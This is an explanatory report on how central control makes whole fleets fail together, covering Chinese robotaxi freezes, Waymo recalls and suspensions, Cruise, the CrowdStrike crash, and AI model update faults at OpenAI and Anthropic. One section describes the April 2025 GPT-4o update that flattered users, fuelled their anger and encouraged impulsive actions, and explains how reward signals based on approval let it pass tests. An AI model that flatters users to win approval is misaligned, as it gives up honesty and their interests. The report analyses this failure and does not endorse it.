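In April, three national agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, called a meeting with officials from cities that had robotaxis or trials of them. The agencies told local governments to conduct a full review and monitor safety more closely. China also stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles, which include robotaxis, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Under the freeze, companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to other cities.

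The government did not announce the freeze, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. Huxiu gives some support to Bloomberg's account. Citing the Chinese business publication Caixin, it reports that regulators ordered companies to inspect their own operations after the shutdown and that several robotaxi companies expanded more slowly.

The freeze also applied to Pony.ai and WeRide, two of Baidu's main rivals, although they had no part in the Wuhan fault. Shares in both companies fell by around 2 percent on the day of Bloomberg's report, while Baidu's fell by as much as 3.9 percent. Their existing services kept running. Pony.ai told Reuters that its cars were operating normally in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen and that its preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were on schedule (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). WeRide's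 service still covered more than 1,000 square kilometres.

Having more than one operator limited how much Baidu's failure affected passengers in those cities. It did not protect the rivals' growth, because all the companies depended on the same regulators for permits. By contrast, California's 2023 suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise applied only to Cruise.

There was a case for a national freeze, because regulators did not know whether other companies' cars would also stop in traffic if their servers failed, and fleets were growing quickly. Pausing growth while local governments checked was much less disruptive than taking every robotaxi off the road. But the freeze also penalised companies whose cars may have handled a lost connection well, and Baidu did not have to cover their losses. Regulators had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested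 that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs.

The industry-wide review ended in late June, and by July 24 some cities had resumed issuing permits. One of the first went to Momenta, another Chinese self-driving company, for trials in Shenzhen. Growth seems to have recovered quickly, at least for Pony.ai, whose fleet grew by about 40 percent in the three months to September 30.

### Wuhan's partial return

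Recovery was much slower for Baidu in Wuhan. Accounts differ on when the service stopped. Apollo Go's customer service told Wang Zhen's outlet, Jiemian, that operations had resumed soon after the shutdown, but FintecDaily reports that customer service confirmed a citywide suspension on April 1. On June 26, Wang Tiemei (2026) wrote in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* that residents had last seen the cars nearly two months earlier, so some may have stayed on the road until late April. By June, rows of the cars stood under covers in car parks. The app still listed Wuhan as an open city, but users who tried to book found no cars available.

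The interruption also spread to other cities where Baidu operates. By late June, Apollo Go had resumed normal service in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, but not in other cities, including Nanjing, Hefei, Ezhou and Jiaxing, according to Wang Tiemei.

Residents began posting videos of moving Apollo Go cars in Wuhan in early July, some with safety drivers inside. In August, people could book rides again in three outlying districts. Users in the economic development zone completed trips, but some in Caidian district placed orders that no car accepted. In November, Wuhan officials said the cars in the development zone were road-testing to prepare for a phased return to commercial trials. This is hard to reconcile with reports of a working service in August, unless those rides counted as tests or Baidu had withdrawn the service again.

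The setback matters to Baidu because Wuhan had been its largest driverless service area in China, at 3,000 square kilometres, and the first city where it said each car's revenue covered its direct running costs. On August 18 Baidu updated the risk notice that users accept when they book. FintecDaily reports that the notice describes the technology as still in testing and lists network faults, lost communication, hacking and power cuts among the known risks. Drivers who run into the back of a stopped robotaxi have not agreed to these risks.

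### A rule for cars cut off from help

China was already writing its first mandatory safety standard for self-driving systems when the Wuhan robotaxis stopped. The industry ministry had started work on it in 2025 and published a draft in February 2026. It finished a later version on June 16 and invited public comments from June 17 to 24, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving* (2026).

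The June draft addresses the kind of failure that probably occurred in Wuhan. Wang Tiemei reports that it allows level 4 cars to use remote assistance but not to depend on it for driving. If communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must respond reasonably by itself, such as by stopping safely. The draft also restricts when the system may switch itself off while the car is moving, so it cannot simply leave a difficult situation to a passenger or the police.

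Regulators approved the final text on July 30 as GB 44721-2026, and it is due to take effect on July 1, 2027. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology says in *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) that the standard covers passenger and goods vehicles with level 3 or level 4 systems. These vehicles must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, and the standard sets out when and how they must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024.

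The requirement now covers where a car stops. Sun Hang, who helped to draft the standard, told the state news agency Xinhua in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线* (2026) that a level 4 car's manoeuvre should aim to stop it in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. A level 3 car should aim for the side of the road. A car that halts in a lane of the Third Ring Road, with working sensors and an exit ahead, would not meet that aim. But this is only an aim, and a car with a serious fault may still have to stop where it is.

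International rules are less developed on this point. The United Nations approved a global regulation for automated driving in June 2026, with China leading the drafting. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a proposal for the next version, counts 19 references to remote functions in the regulation, which defines only remote termination. The proposal recommends defining remote monitoring, assistance and intervention separately. Until regulators agree on these terms, two countries could both ban dependence on "remote support" and mean different things by it.

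The Chinese standard mainly regulates vehicles and their manufacturers. Inspectors will examine a manufacturer's safety procedures and its safety file for the vehicle, then test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. These tests could show whether one car pulls over when it loses its connection. The ministry's announcement does not mention testing how a whole fleet responds to losing contact at once, or whether the operator has enough recovery crews and telephone staff. Even if every car pulls over safely, a city could lose hundreds of taxis in the same minute, with all their passengers trying to reach customer service.

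A separate change to the law could give manufacturers a stronger reason to avoid such stops. On August 25, China's legislature began considering a revision to the road traffic law that would hold manufacturers or importers responsible for traffic violations that occur while a self-driving system is active. A company that blamed something else would have to prove it. The ministry also plans a system for exchanging data on safety incidents, which could let Pony.ai or WeRide learn the cause of a failure like Baidu's without waiting for Baidu to publish it.

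## Storms, recalls and suspensions that stop whole robotaxi fleets

In San Francisco and Wuhan, robotaxis stopped because help from outside the car was late or could not be reached. A fleet can also stop while all of its support is working. Its cars run the same software and therefore have the same limits, so a storm, defect or official order that stops one car usually stops the rest.

Taxi drivers differ in how much rain they are willing to work in, so the number of taxis falls gradually as the rain gets heavier. A robotaxi operator approves one set of roads and weather conditions for all its cars, so a slight increase in rain may stop the whole fleet at once.

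Cars that share the same limits also tend to repeat each other's mistakes. On December 11, 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup, according to Waymo's account in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Nobody was hurt. Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare, and it probably was. But once the first car had misjudged where the pickup was going, the next Waymo to come up behind it was likely to do the same, whereas a second human driver might well have steered around it.

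### Floods and fireworks

Heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco Bay on Wednesday, November 18, 2026. Waymo had tracked the storm and put fewer cars on the road, but it did not pause the service until about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). By then several cars had failed to get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). On Oak Street, where water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes, a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). The service was still off at 3 p.m.

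Stopping in front of water of unknown depth is sensible for a single car. Seven months earlier, on April 20, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio had slowed down at a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and then driven in. The flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026). That same day, Waymo changed its weather rules and maps to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The change reached all 3,791 cars in the driverless fleet, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), so one accident in Texas changed where robotaxis could drive in California.

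Such a restriction protects passengers but means more storms will take cars out of service. Waymo still had no permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

Waymo acted sooner when the next storm approached. On Sunday, November 22, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, announced that the company had agreed to pause service from Monday, before heavy rain and king tides arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). King tides are unusually high tides that can flood low-lying streets. The pause covered the Bay Area in the week of Thanksgiving (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). It addressed the main complaint about the December 2025 blackout, that Waymo had suspended service too late, but it left passengers without Waymo rides during a busy travel week.

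Crowds can also strand a fleet. After the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos stalled in gridlock, and several ran out of battery and had to wait for a tow (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Some stood still for up to 20 minutes. Other drivers got out to shout at the stalled cars, which had nobody at the wheel. Waymo's staff and city crews needed several hours to clear them (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

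The battery failures were linked, even though each car has its own battery. The cars had probably all worked the same busy evening, and they then sat in the same jam with their computers still drawing power. A dead car also lengthens the jam for the cars behind it, which drains their batteries further. Waymo knew the date of the fireworks long in advance and could have kept cars with low batteries away from the crowd.

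At least two Waymos also drove over lit fireworks that weekend. Trock reports that both caught fire, while Popa mentions only one fire. The passenger in one of the cars got out unhurt.

### How a software recall works

An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA. The report covers the defect, the events that led to its discovery and the number of vehicles affected. For ordinary cars, the manufacturer then writes to the owners and asks them to take their cars to a dealer for repair, but some never do. Waymo owns all its cars, so it has no other owners to notify and sends the repair to the cars over the air.

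The recall of June 2024 shows why a report names the whole fleet. On May 21 an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four things to be true at once:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface for driving.
- The car's perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
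- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else nearby that the car would have steered around.

Only one car had hit a pole, but any of the others would probably have hit it in the same position. Waymo therefore recalled 672 cars, its entire fleet, as WTOP's *Waymo recalls more than 600 self driving vehicles* (2024) confirms. In all six of the Waymo reports from 2024 to July 2026 described here, the company estimated that 100 percent of the recalled cars had the defect, whereas a carmaker recalling cars over a batch of badly made bolts might estimate a few percent.

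A recall does not by itself take cars off the road. After the pole crash, Alex Ansley, who headed NHTSA's recall division, told Waymo that it must follow the usual rules, including eight quarterly progress reports and a ban on supplying defective equipment until it is repaired. A company that has no remedy yet must file an amended report once it has one, as NHTSA reminded Waymo after the San Antonio flood. In the meantime, the company largely decides how far to restrict its cars.

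| Recall | Defect | Cars | From first known incident to last car updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Misjudged the path of a vehicle under tow at an angle | 444 | 32 days |
| June 2024 | Could hit poles within the roadway | 672 | 16 days |
| May 2025 | Hit gates and chains across the road | 1,212 | About 25 months |
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 56 days |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for floods on faster roads | 3,791 | Restricted the same day, with no permanent fix at the time of filing |
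| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 79 days |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No permanent fix by November 30 |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand | 4,488 | Fixed before filing |

The fleet has grown tenfold in under three years, so a recall or a mistake in the driving software now affects ten times as many cars as it did in early 2024.

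A recall's date is a poor guide to when passengers were at risk. Waymo had already repaired every car when it filed each of its first four recall reports. The delay was extreme in the recall over collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. By December 26, 2024, Waymo had finished installing improved software that largely fixed the defect, but it decided on a recall only in May 2025, a year after NHTSA had opened an investigation.

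Remote repairs can take weeks. Restrictions can reach the whole fleet on the day of an accident, as they did after the San Antonio flood, but installing new software on every car took from five days for the pole defect to seven weeks for the gates. Before installation starts, Waymo also needs time to find the fault, write a correction and test it.

### School buses and a fault that came in an update

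American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped for buses and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. The fault came from an update Waymo had sent to its cars.

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no trouble with school buses until a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car moved off to let the bus through. Waymo sent the release to most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident was on September 22, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

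Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and between November 5 and 17 the company sent a correction to all 3,067 cars in a *staged rollout*, in which an operator updates a small part of a fleet first and the rest only if that part keeps working properly. A staged rollout leaves some cars with the old fault for longer. The last of the 12 traffic citations that Waymo linked to the defect was on November 14, before the rollout finished. But if Waymo had updated every car at once and the correction had contained a worse mistake, the whole fleet would have had it.

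Austin's school district counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the school day until the company could be sure they would obey the law. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times "as requested" or planned to, but NHTSA did not order it to stop. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers but should behave better around buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

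The correction does not seem to have been enough. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further school-bus incidents in Austin, including two on January 12 and 14, 2026, about two months after the last car received the correction. Investigators have not yet determined the cause, but if the correction was incomplete, every car had the same flaw.

### The end of Cruise

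One crash can also take a whole fleet off the road permanently. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a lane, as the Wuhan shutdown showed, but only if the car can tell that nobody is in the way. Any other Cruise car might have made the same mistake.

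California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, after finding that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The dispute was partly over whether Cruise had shown officials the video of its car dragging the woman. Cruise then stopped its driverless service in other states and recalled its cars to change how they respond to a collision. The business never recovered, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

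Although new software could correct the cars' response to a crash, it could not restore the regulator's trust. All of an operator's cars depend on its reputation with regulators as well as on its code. If the company conceals one car's mistake, officials have reason to doubt what it says about the others.

### California's freeway order

The DMV's order against Waymo in November 2026 was narrower and followed a failed repair. In Phoenix, one Waymo on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about planned closures. On May 18, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Some cars had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much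 weight to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and wrote new software that made its cars better at recognising construction zones and slowed them when they might be in one. It began installing the update on June 16, started to resume freeway trips on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted eight cases of its cars driving in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The DMV said that three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to use the shoulder to pass police cars that were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury.

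Together, the two freeway recalls list 24 incidents, at least 15 of which happened on three days. If cars misread closures independently, the incidents should have been more spread out. Some clustering would occur anyway, since a badly marked closure on a busy route confuses more drivers, human or automated. But a human driver who sees the car in front enter a closed lane may recognise the mistake, while a second Waymo runs the same software as the first and may repeat it.

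The DMV's order took effect on November 11, but the department did not announce it until November 17. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the order applies to Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing. It will stay in force until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem. Waymo will have to gather much of that evidence off the freeways, for example in simulation or on closed courses.

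The order covers only California, but Waymo took its cars off freeways everywhere else too. It had offered freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo said it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Florida's regulators had issued no order, but cars in Miami run the same software as those near Burlingame. Waymo would have found it hard to explain why they were safe in only one of those places.

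On November 19 Waymo filed the two recalls at the bottom of the table. One concerns closed lanes. Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways for now, and on November 30 it was still working on a permanent remedy. The other concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. This is common after a power cut, when many robotaxis may encounter an officer's signals on the same evening.

### What it costs to stop a fleet

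Passengers with other ways to travel lose little when a small fleet stops. The loss grows faster than the fleet does, because each trip the fleet takes over is also one that its competitors are no longer equipped to carry. Suppose a fleet carries a share *s* of a city's taxi trips and the other operators can carry a fraction *k* more than they usually do. If the fleet stops, the share of trips that nobody can carry is

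*s* − *k*(1 − *s*)

or zero, if that is negative. Let *k* be 0.2. A fleet with 10 percent of the trips can stop without stranding anyone, because the others have room for another 18 percent. If the fleet has 30 percent, the others can take on 14, and 16 percent of the city's trips do not happen. At 60 percent the others can take on only 8, so the city loses more than half of its taxi trips. In a storm *k* may be close to zero, since demand rises and some human drivers stay at home.

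A regulator in the first city can suspend the fleet on a suspicion and reverse the decision if it proves wrong. In the third city, officials would want strong evidence first, although a defect there would put six times as many trips at risk. Suspending a fleet can also put passengers at greater risk. According to Rivers, Waymo puts its rate of serious crashes 95 percent below that of human drivers. If that is right, some passengers who switch to ordinary taxis during a suspension will be hurt in crashes that the robotaxis would have avoided.

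So far, there is little sign that dependence on robotaxis has made California's regulators reluctant to act. The DMV suspended Cruise within weeks of the crash and restricted Waymo two days after the Burlingame incidents, without waiting for an injury. NHTSA's email about the school buses was gentler, but one email is weak evidence of reluctance, and the agency was investigating at the time. Waymo still carries a modest share of travel in most of its cities, and restricting it would be harder if it reaches its planned 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

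Regulators can limit the disruption by stopping only what is dangerous. The freeway order let Waymo's cars keep driving on city streets, and Austin's schools asked for a halt only near schools and only at certain hours. Such rules would be hard to enforce on thousands of human taxi drivers, but a fleet operator can apply them to every car in a day. Central control therefore makes full suspensions necessary less often.

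Sometimes an operator could also go back to an earlier version of the software. The school-bus fault appeared only with the August release, so restoring the previous version would probably have removed it without taking any cars off the road. It would also have brought back whatever problems the August release had solved, and Waymo chose to write a fix instead. For floods and freeway closures, there may have been no earlier version that did better, in which case the only immediate remedy was to keep the cars away.

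## Faulty updates at CrowdStrike in 2024 and ChatGPT in 2025

Reversing a faulty update by restoring an earlier version works only if the machines can still receive that version. On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. Nothing crashed, and OpenAI could restore the old version from its own servers, but it took days to recognise how bad the update was.

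### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches a company's computers for signs of an attack. It runs on each computer as a program called a sensor, part of which runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A failure in an ordinary program usually closes only that program, but a failure in the kernel can crash the whole computer. Falcon includes AI models, though they did not cause the 2024 crash. Falcon resembles an AI fleet because one company could change the software on millions of machines within minutes.

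CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New sensor code goes first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Data files with patterns for recognising new attacks, which CrowdStrike designed for speed, went to every online sensor without these stages.

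The flaw arrived in the sensor code, in a version released on February 28, 2024. That version added a check for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces what happened next:

- The definition of the new check listed 21 fields that a pattern could match, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.
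- In testing, and in the first patterns that CrowdStrike released that spring, field 21 contained a wildcard. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value.
- On July 19 CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a particular value in field 21. The company's validator, a program that checks such files before release, passed it because the definition listed 21 fields.
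- The sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list, an error that programmers call an out-of-bounds read. There was no valid data at that address, and Windows crashed.

Restarting did not help, because the faulty file was already on the disk and Windows loads CrowdStrike's kernel driver early in startup. A computer could read the file and crash again before downloading a replacement.

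CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. It did not affect Macs, Linux machines, or Windows computers that had an older sensor or stayed offline for those 78 minutes. The release began just after midnight in New York, so many American office computers were probably off, while those in hospitals and airports were running.

CrowdStrike released the sensor code in stages in February, but this could not have revealed the flaw because no pattern yet used field 21. Releasing the July file in stages would have exposed it almost at once. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that CrowdStrike had relied on its validator instead of testing how each update ran on real machines.

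### Millions of repairs by hand

Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints* explains how to repair an affected computer. Someone had to start it in recovery or safe mode, find the files whose names began with "C-00000291", delete them and restart. Microsoft also offered a tool that ran from a USB stick, but someone still had to take it to each machine. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need that computer's recovery key.

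At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours, or about a thousand years of full-time work by one person. Thousands of technicians worked in parallel, and by July 29 about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of Windows machines affected by the faulty update at 8.5 million, less than one percent of the total. The disruption was still widespread because CrowdStrike's customers include many companies that run critical services. A regulator who looked only at CrowdStrike's share of the world's computers would have badly underestimated the risk.

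Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), a press release from a company that sells insurance against technology outages, estimates the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. A quarter of them lost money. Healthcare companies lost $1.9 billion and banks $1.1 billion. All six airlines on the list were affected and lost about $860 million in total, so a traveller who switched airlines could well have had the same problem. The 130 manufacturers on the list lost only $36 million in total. Parametrix puts the average manufacturer's loss at $6 million, which suggests that only about six manufacturers were affected.

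Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10 to 20 percent of the $5.4 billion in losses. Fortune (2024) reports wider estimates of insured losses, $300 million to $1 billion from the broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the analytics firm CyberCube. Guy Carpenter also estimated that the outage affected fewer than one percent of the world's companies with cyber insurance. An insurer with many small customers could therefore absorb the claims easily, even though the outage had reached every large airline. Some claims took years to settle. In July 2026 United Airlines was suing an insurer, Homesite, over a $5 million share of its losses after seven other insurers had paid theirs, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

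### What a one percent release would have changed

If CrowdStrike had sent the file to one percent of those 8.5 million computers and watched them for an hour before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed. The sensors on those machines would have stopped reporting, making the failure obvious, and the other 8.4 million would never have received the file. At 15 minutes each, the repairs would have taken about 21,000 hours instead of two million. In a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, the same precaution would limit a bad update to 40 cars.

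The benefit depends on someone noticing the fault in time. Let *f* be the share of the fleet that gets the update first and *d* the probability that the operator detects a fault before releasing the update to everyone else. If a faulty update harms every unit that receives it, the expected share of the fleet harmed is

1 − *d*(1 − *f*)

If *f* is one percent and detection is certain, the expected share is one percent. If *d* is 0.9, the expected share rises to about 11 percent, because one faulty update in ten goes on to reach everyone. Shrinking the first group to 0.1 percent would then lower the expected share only to about 10 percent, while raising *d* to 0.99 would lower it to about 2 percent. Once the first group is small, an operator gains much more from improving detection than from shrinking the group further.

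### How a flattering ChatGPT passed its tests

OpenAI first tried its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on a small number of users, and they liked it. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

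To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores combine several *reward signals*, measures of qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

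A thumbs-down often identifies a bad answer, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI then tested the update in several ways. The update did well on prepared questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In the trial with real users, OpenAI compared the new model with the old one on users' ratings, preferences and usage.

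That trial was a poor check on this fault. A model trained partly to earn approval will probably do well in a trial that measures approval, even if its answers are worse for users. Because the training and the trial shared this weakness, the trial gave much less assurance than an independent test would have.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. OpenAI disclosed their doubts in its second account, on May 2.

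OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous model. The process took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

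Unlike CrowdStrike's customers, ChatGPT's users did not have to repair anything, which was a large advantage. But restoring the model could not undo decisions that people had already made with ChatGPT's encouragement. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its two accounts how many people the update harmed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If the update led one user in 100,000 to do something harmful, that would be 5,000 people. A trial with one percent of users would have included about 50 of them among five million, and the thumbs-up ratings might still have risen.

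### A month of worse answers from Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the three separate bugs that Anthropic eventually found in the systems that run the model.

The longest-lasting bug wrongly sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, which would let the model read much longer texts. From August 5, the bug affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed work among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31.

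The 24 days at 0.8 percent were in effect an accidental staged rollout. They lasted far longer than most planned trials, yet Anthropic still did not identify the fault before it spread.

The share of users affected was higher than the share of requests, because someone who sends many requests is more likely to encounter a rare fault. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Anthropic's system also tended to keep a user's follow-up requests on the same server, so some people had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google were much less exposed. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

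The other two bugs began in late August on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for AI. A wrong setting made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code. A change to the code that picks each next word also exposed a flaw in the *compiler*, the program that translates the model's operations into instructions for the chips. The flaw sometimes made the system discard the most likely word. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, then removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding the compiler's flaw, as the wildcard had hidden CrowdStrike's missing value.

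Anthropic released changes to a small group first and ran tests, but the tests missed the problems users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its final answer can still pass. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different servers, so the complaints contradicted one another. When complaints surged on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. *Model output quality* (2025), an incident notice Anthropic posted on September 9, reported that the company had found and fixed two of the bugs, the first of which had appeared five weeks earlier.

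Faults that produce an error message are much quicker to find. On December 14, 2025, a wrong network setting made requests to several Claude models fail. Anthropic corrected it in 78 minutes (*Elevated errors across many models*, 2025), the same time CrowdStrike had taken.

| Fault | What users could notice | Time until the company withdrew or fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's faulty file | Computers crashed | 78 minutes |
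| Claude's network setting | Requests failed | 78 minutes |
| GPT-4o update | Flattery and too much agreement | 3 days to the first correction, about 5 to full withdrawal |
| Claude's stray characters | Foreign characters and broken code | 8 days |
| Claude's discarded words | Worse answers | About 10 to 18 days, depending on the model |
| Claude's misrouted requests | Worse answers for some users | 30 days to the first fix, 44 until it reached every platform |

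Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, with mixed effects. The two bugs on Anthropic's TPU servers did not affect customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google. But engineers have to check every change on each kind of chip, and differences between the chips made the complaints harder to interpret. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether the flexibility was worth it. It also quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code.

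### Where a small first release fails

A rare fault may not appear in the first group. Suppose an update contains a fault that appears once every 10,000 hours of driving. In a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, it would appear about every two and a half hours, but there is only a 0.4 percent chance that it would appear among the 40 cars in the first group within an hour. For a 95 percent chance, those cars would need about 30,000 hours of driving between them, or about a month with all 40 driving nonstop. Among the 85,000 computers in the CrowdStrike example, an equally rare fault would appear eight or nine times in the first hour. An hour's trial therefore suits a huge fleet of computers much better than a few thousand cars. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, could appear only when a car met a stopped bus with its lights flashing, which few cars do in any given hour.

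Other faults take time to develop, however many units receive the update. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to discard old reasoning from any session left idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept discarding reasoning at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A one-hour trial of new sessions could not have caught this, even if it had included every user.

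Small declines in quality are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of coding tasks and an update lowers the rate to 77 percent. Testers would have to run about 2,900 separate tasks on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the decline by the usual standard of statistical significance. They would need fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks, but they could easily miss the decline with only a few hundred.

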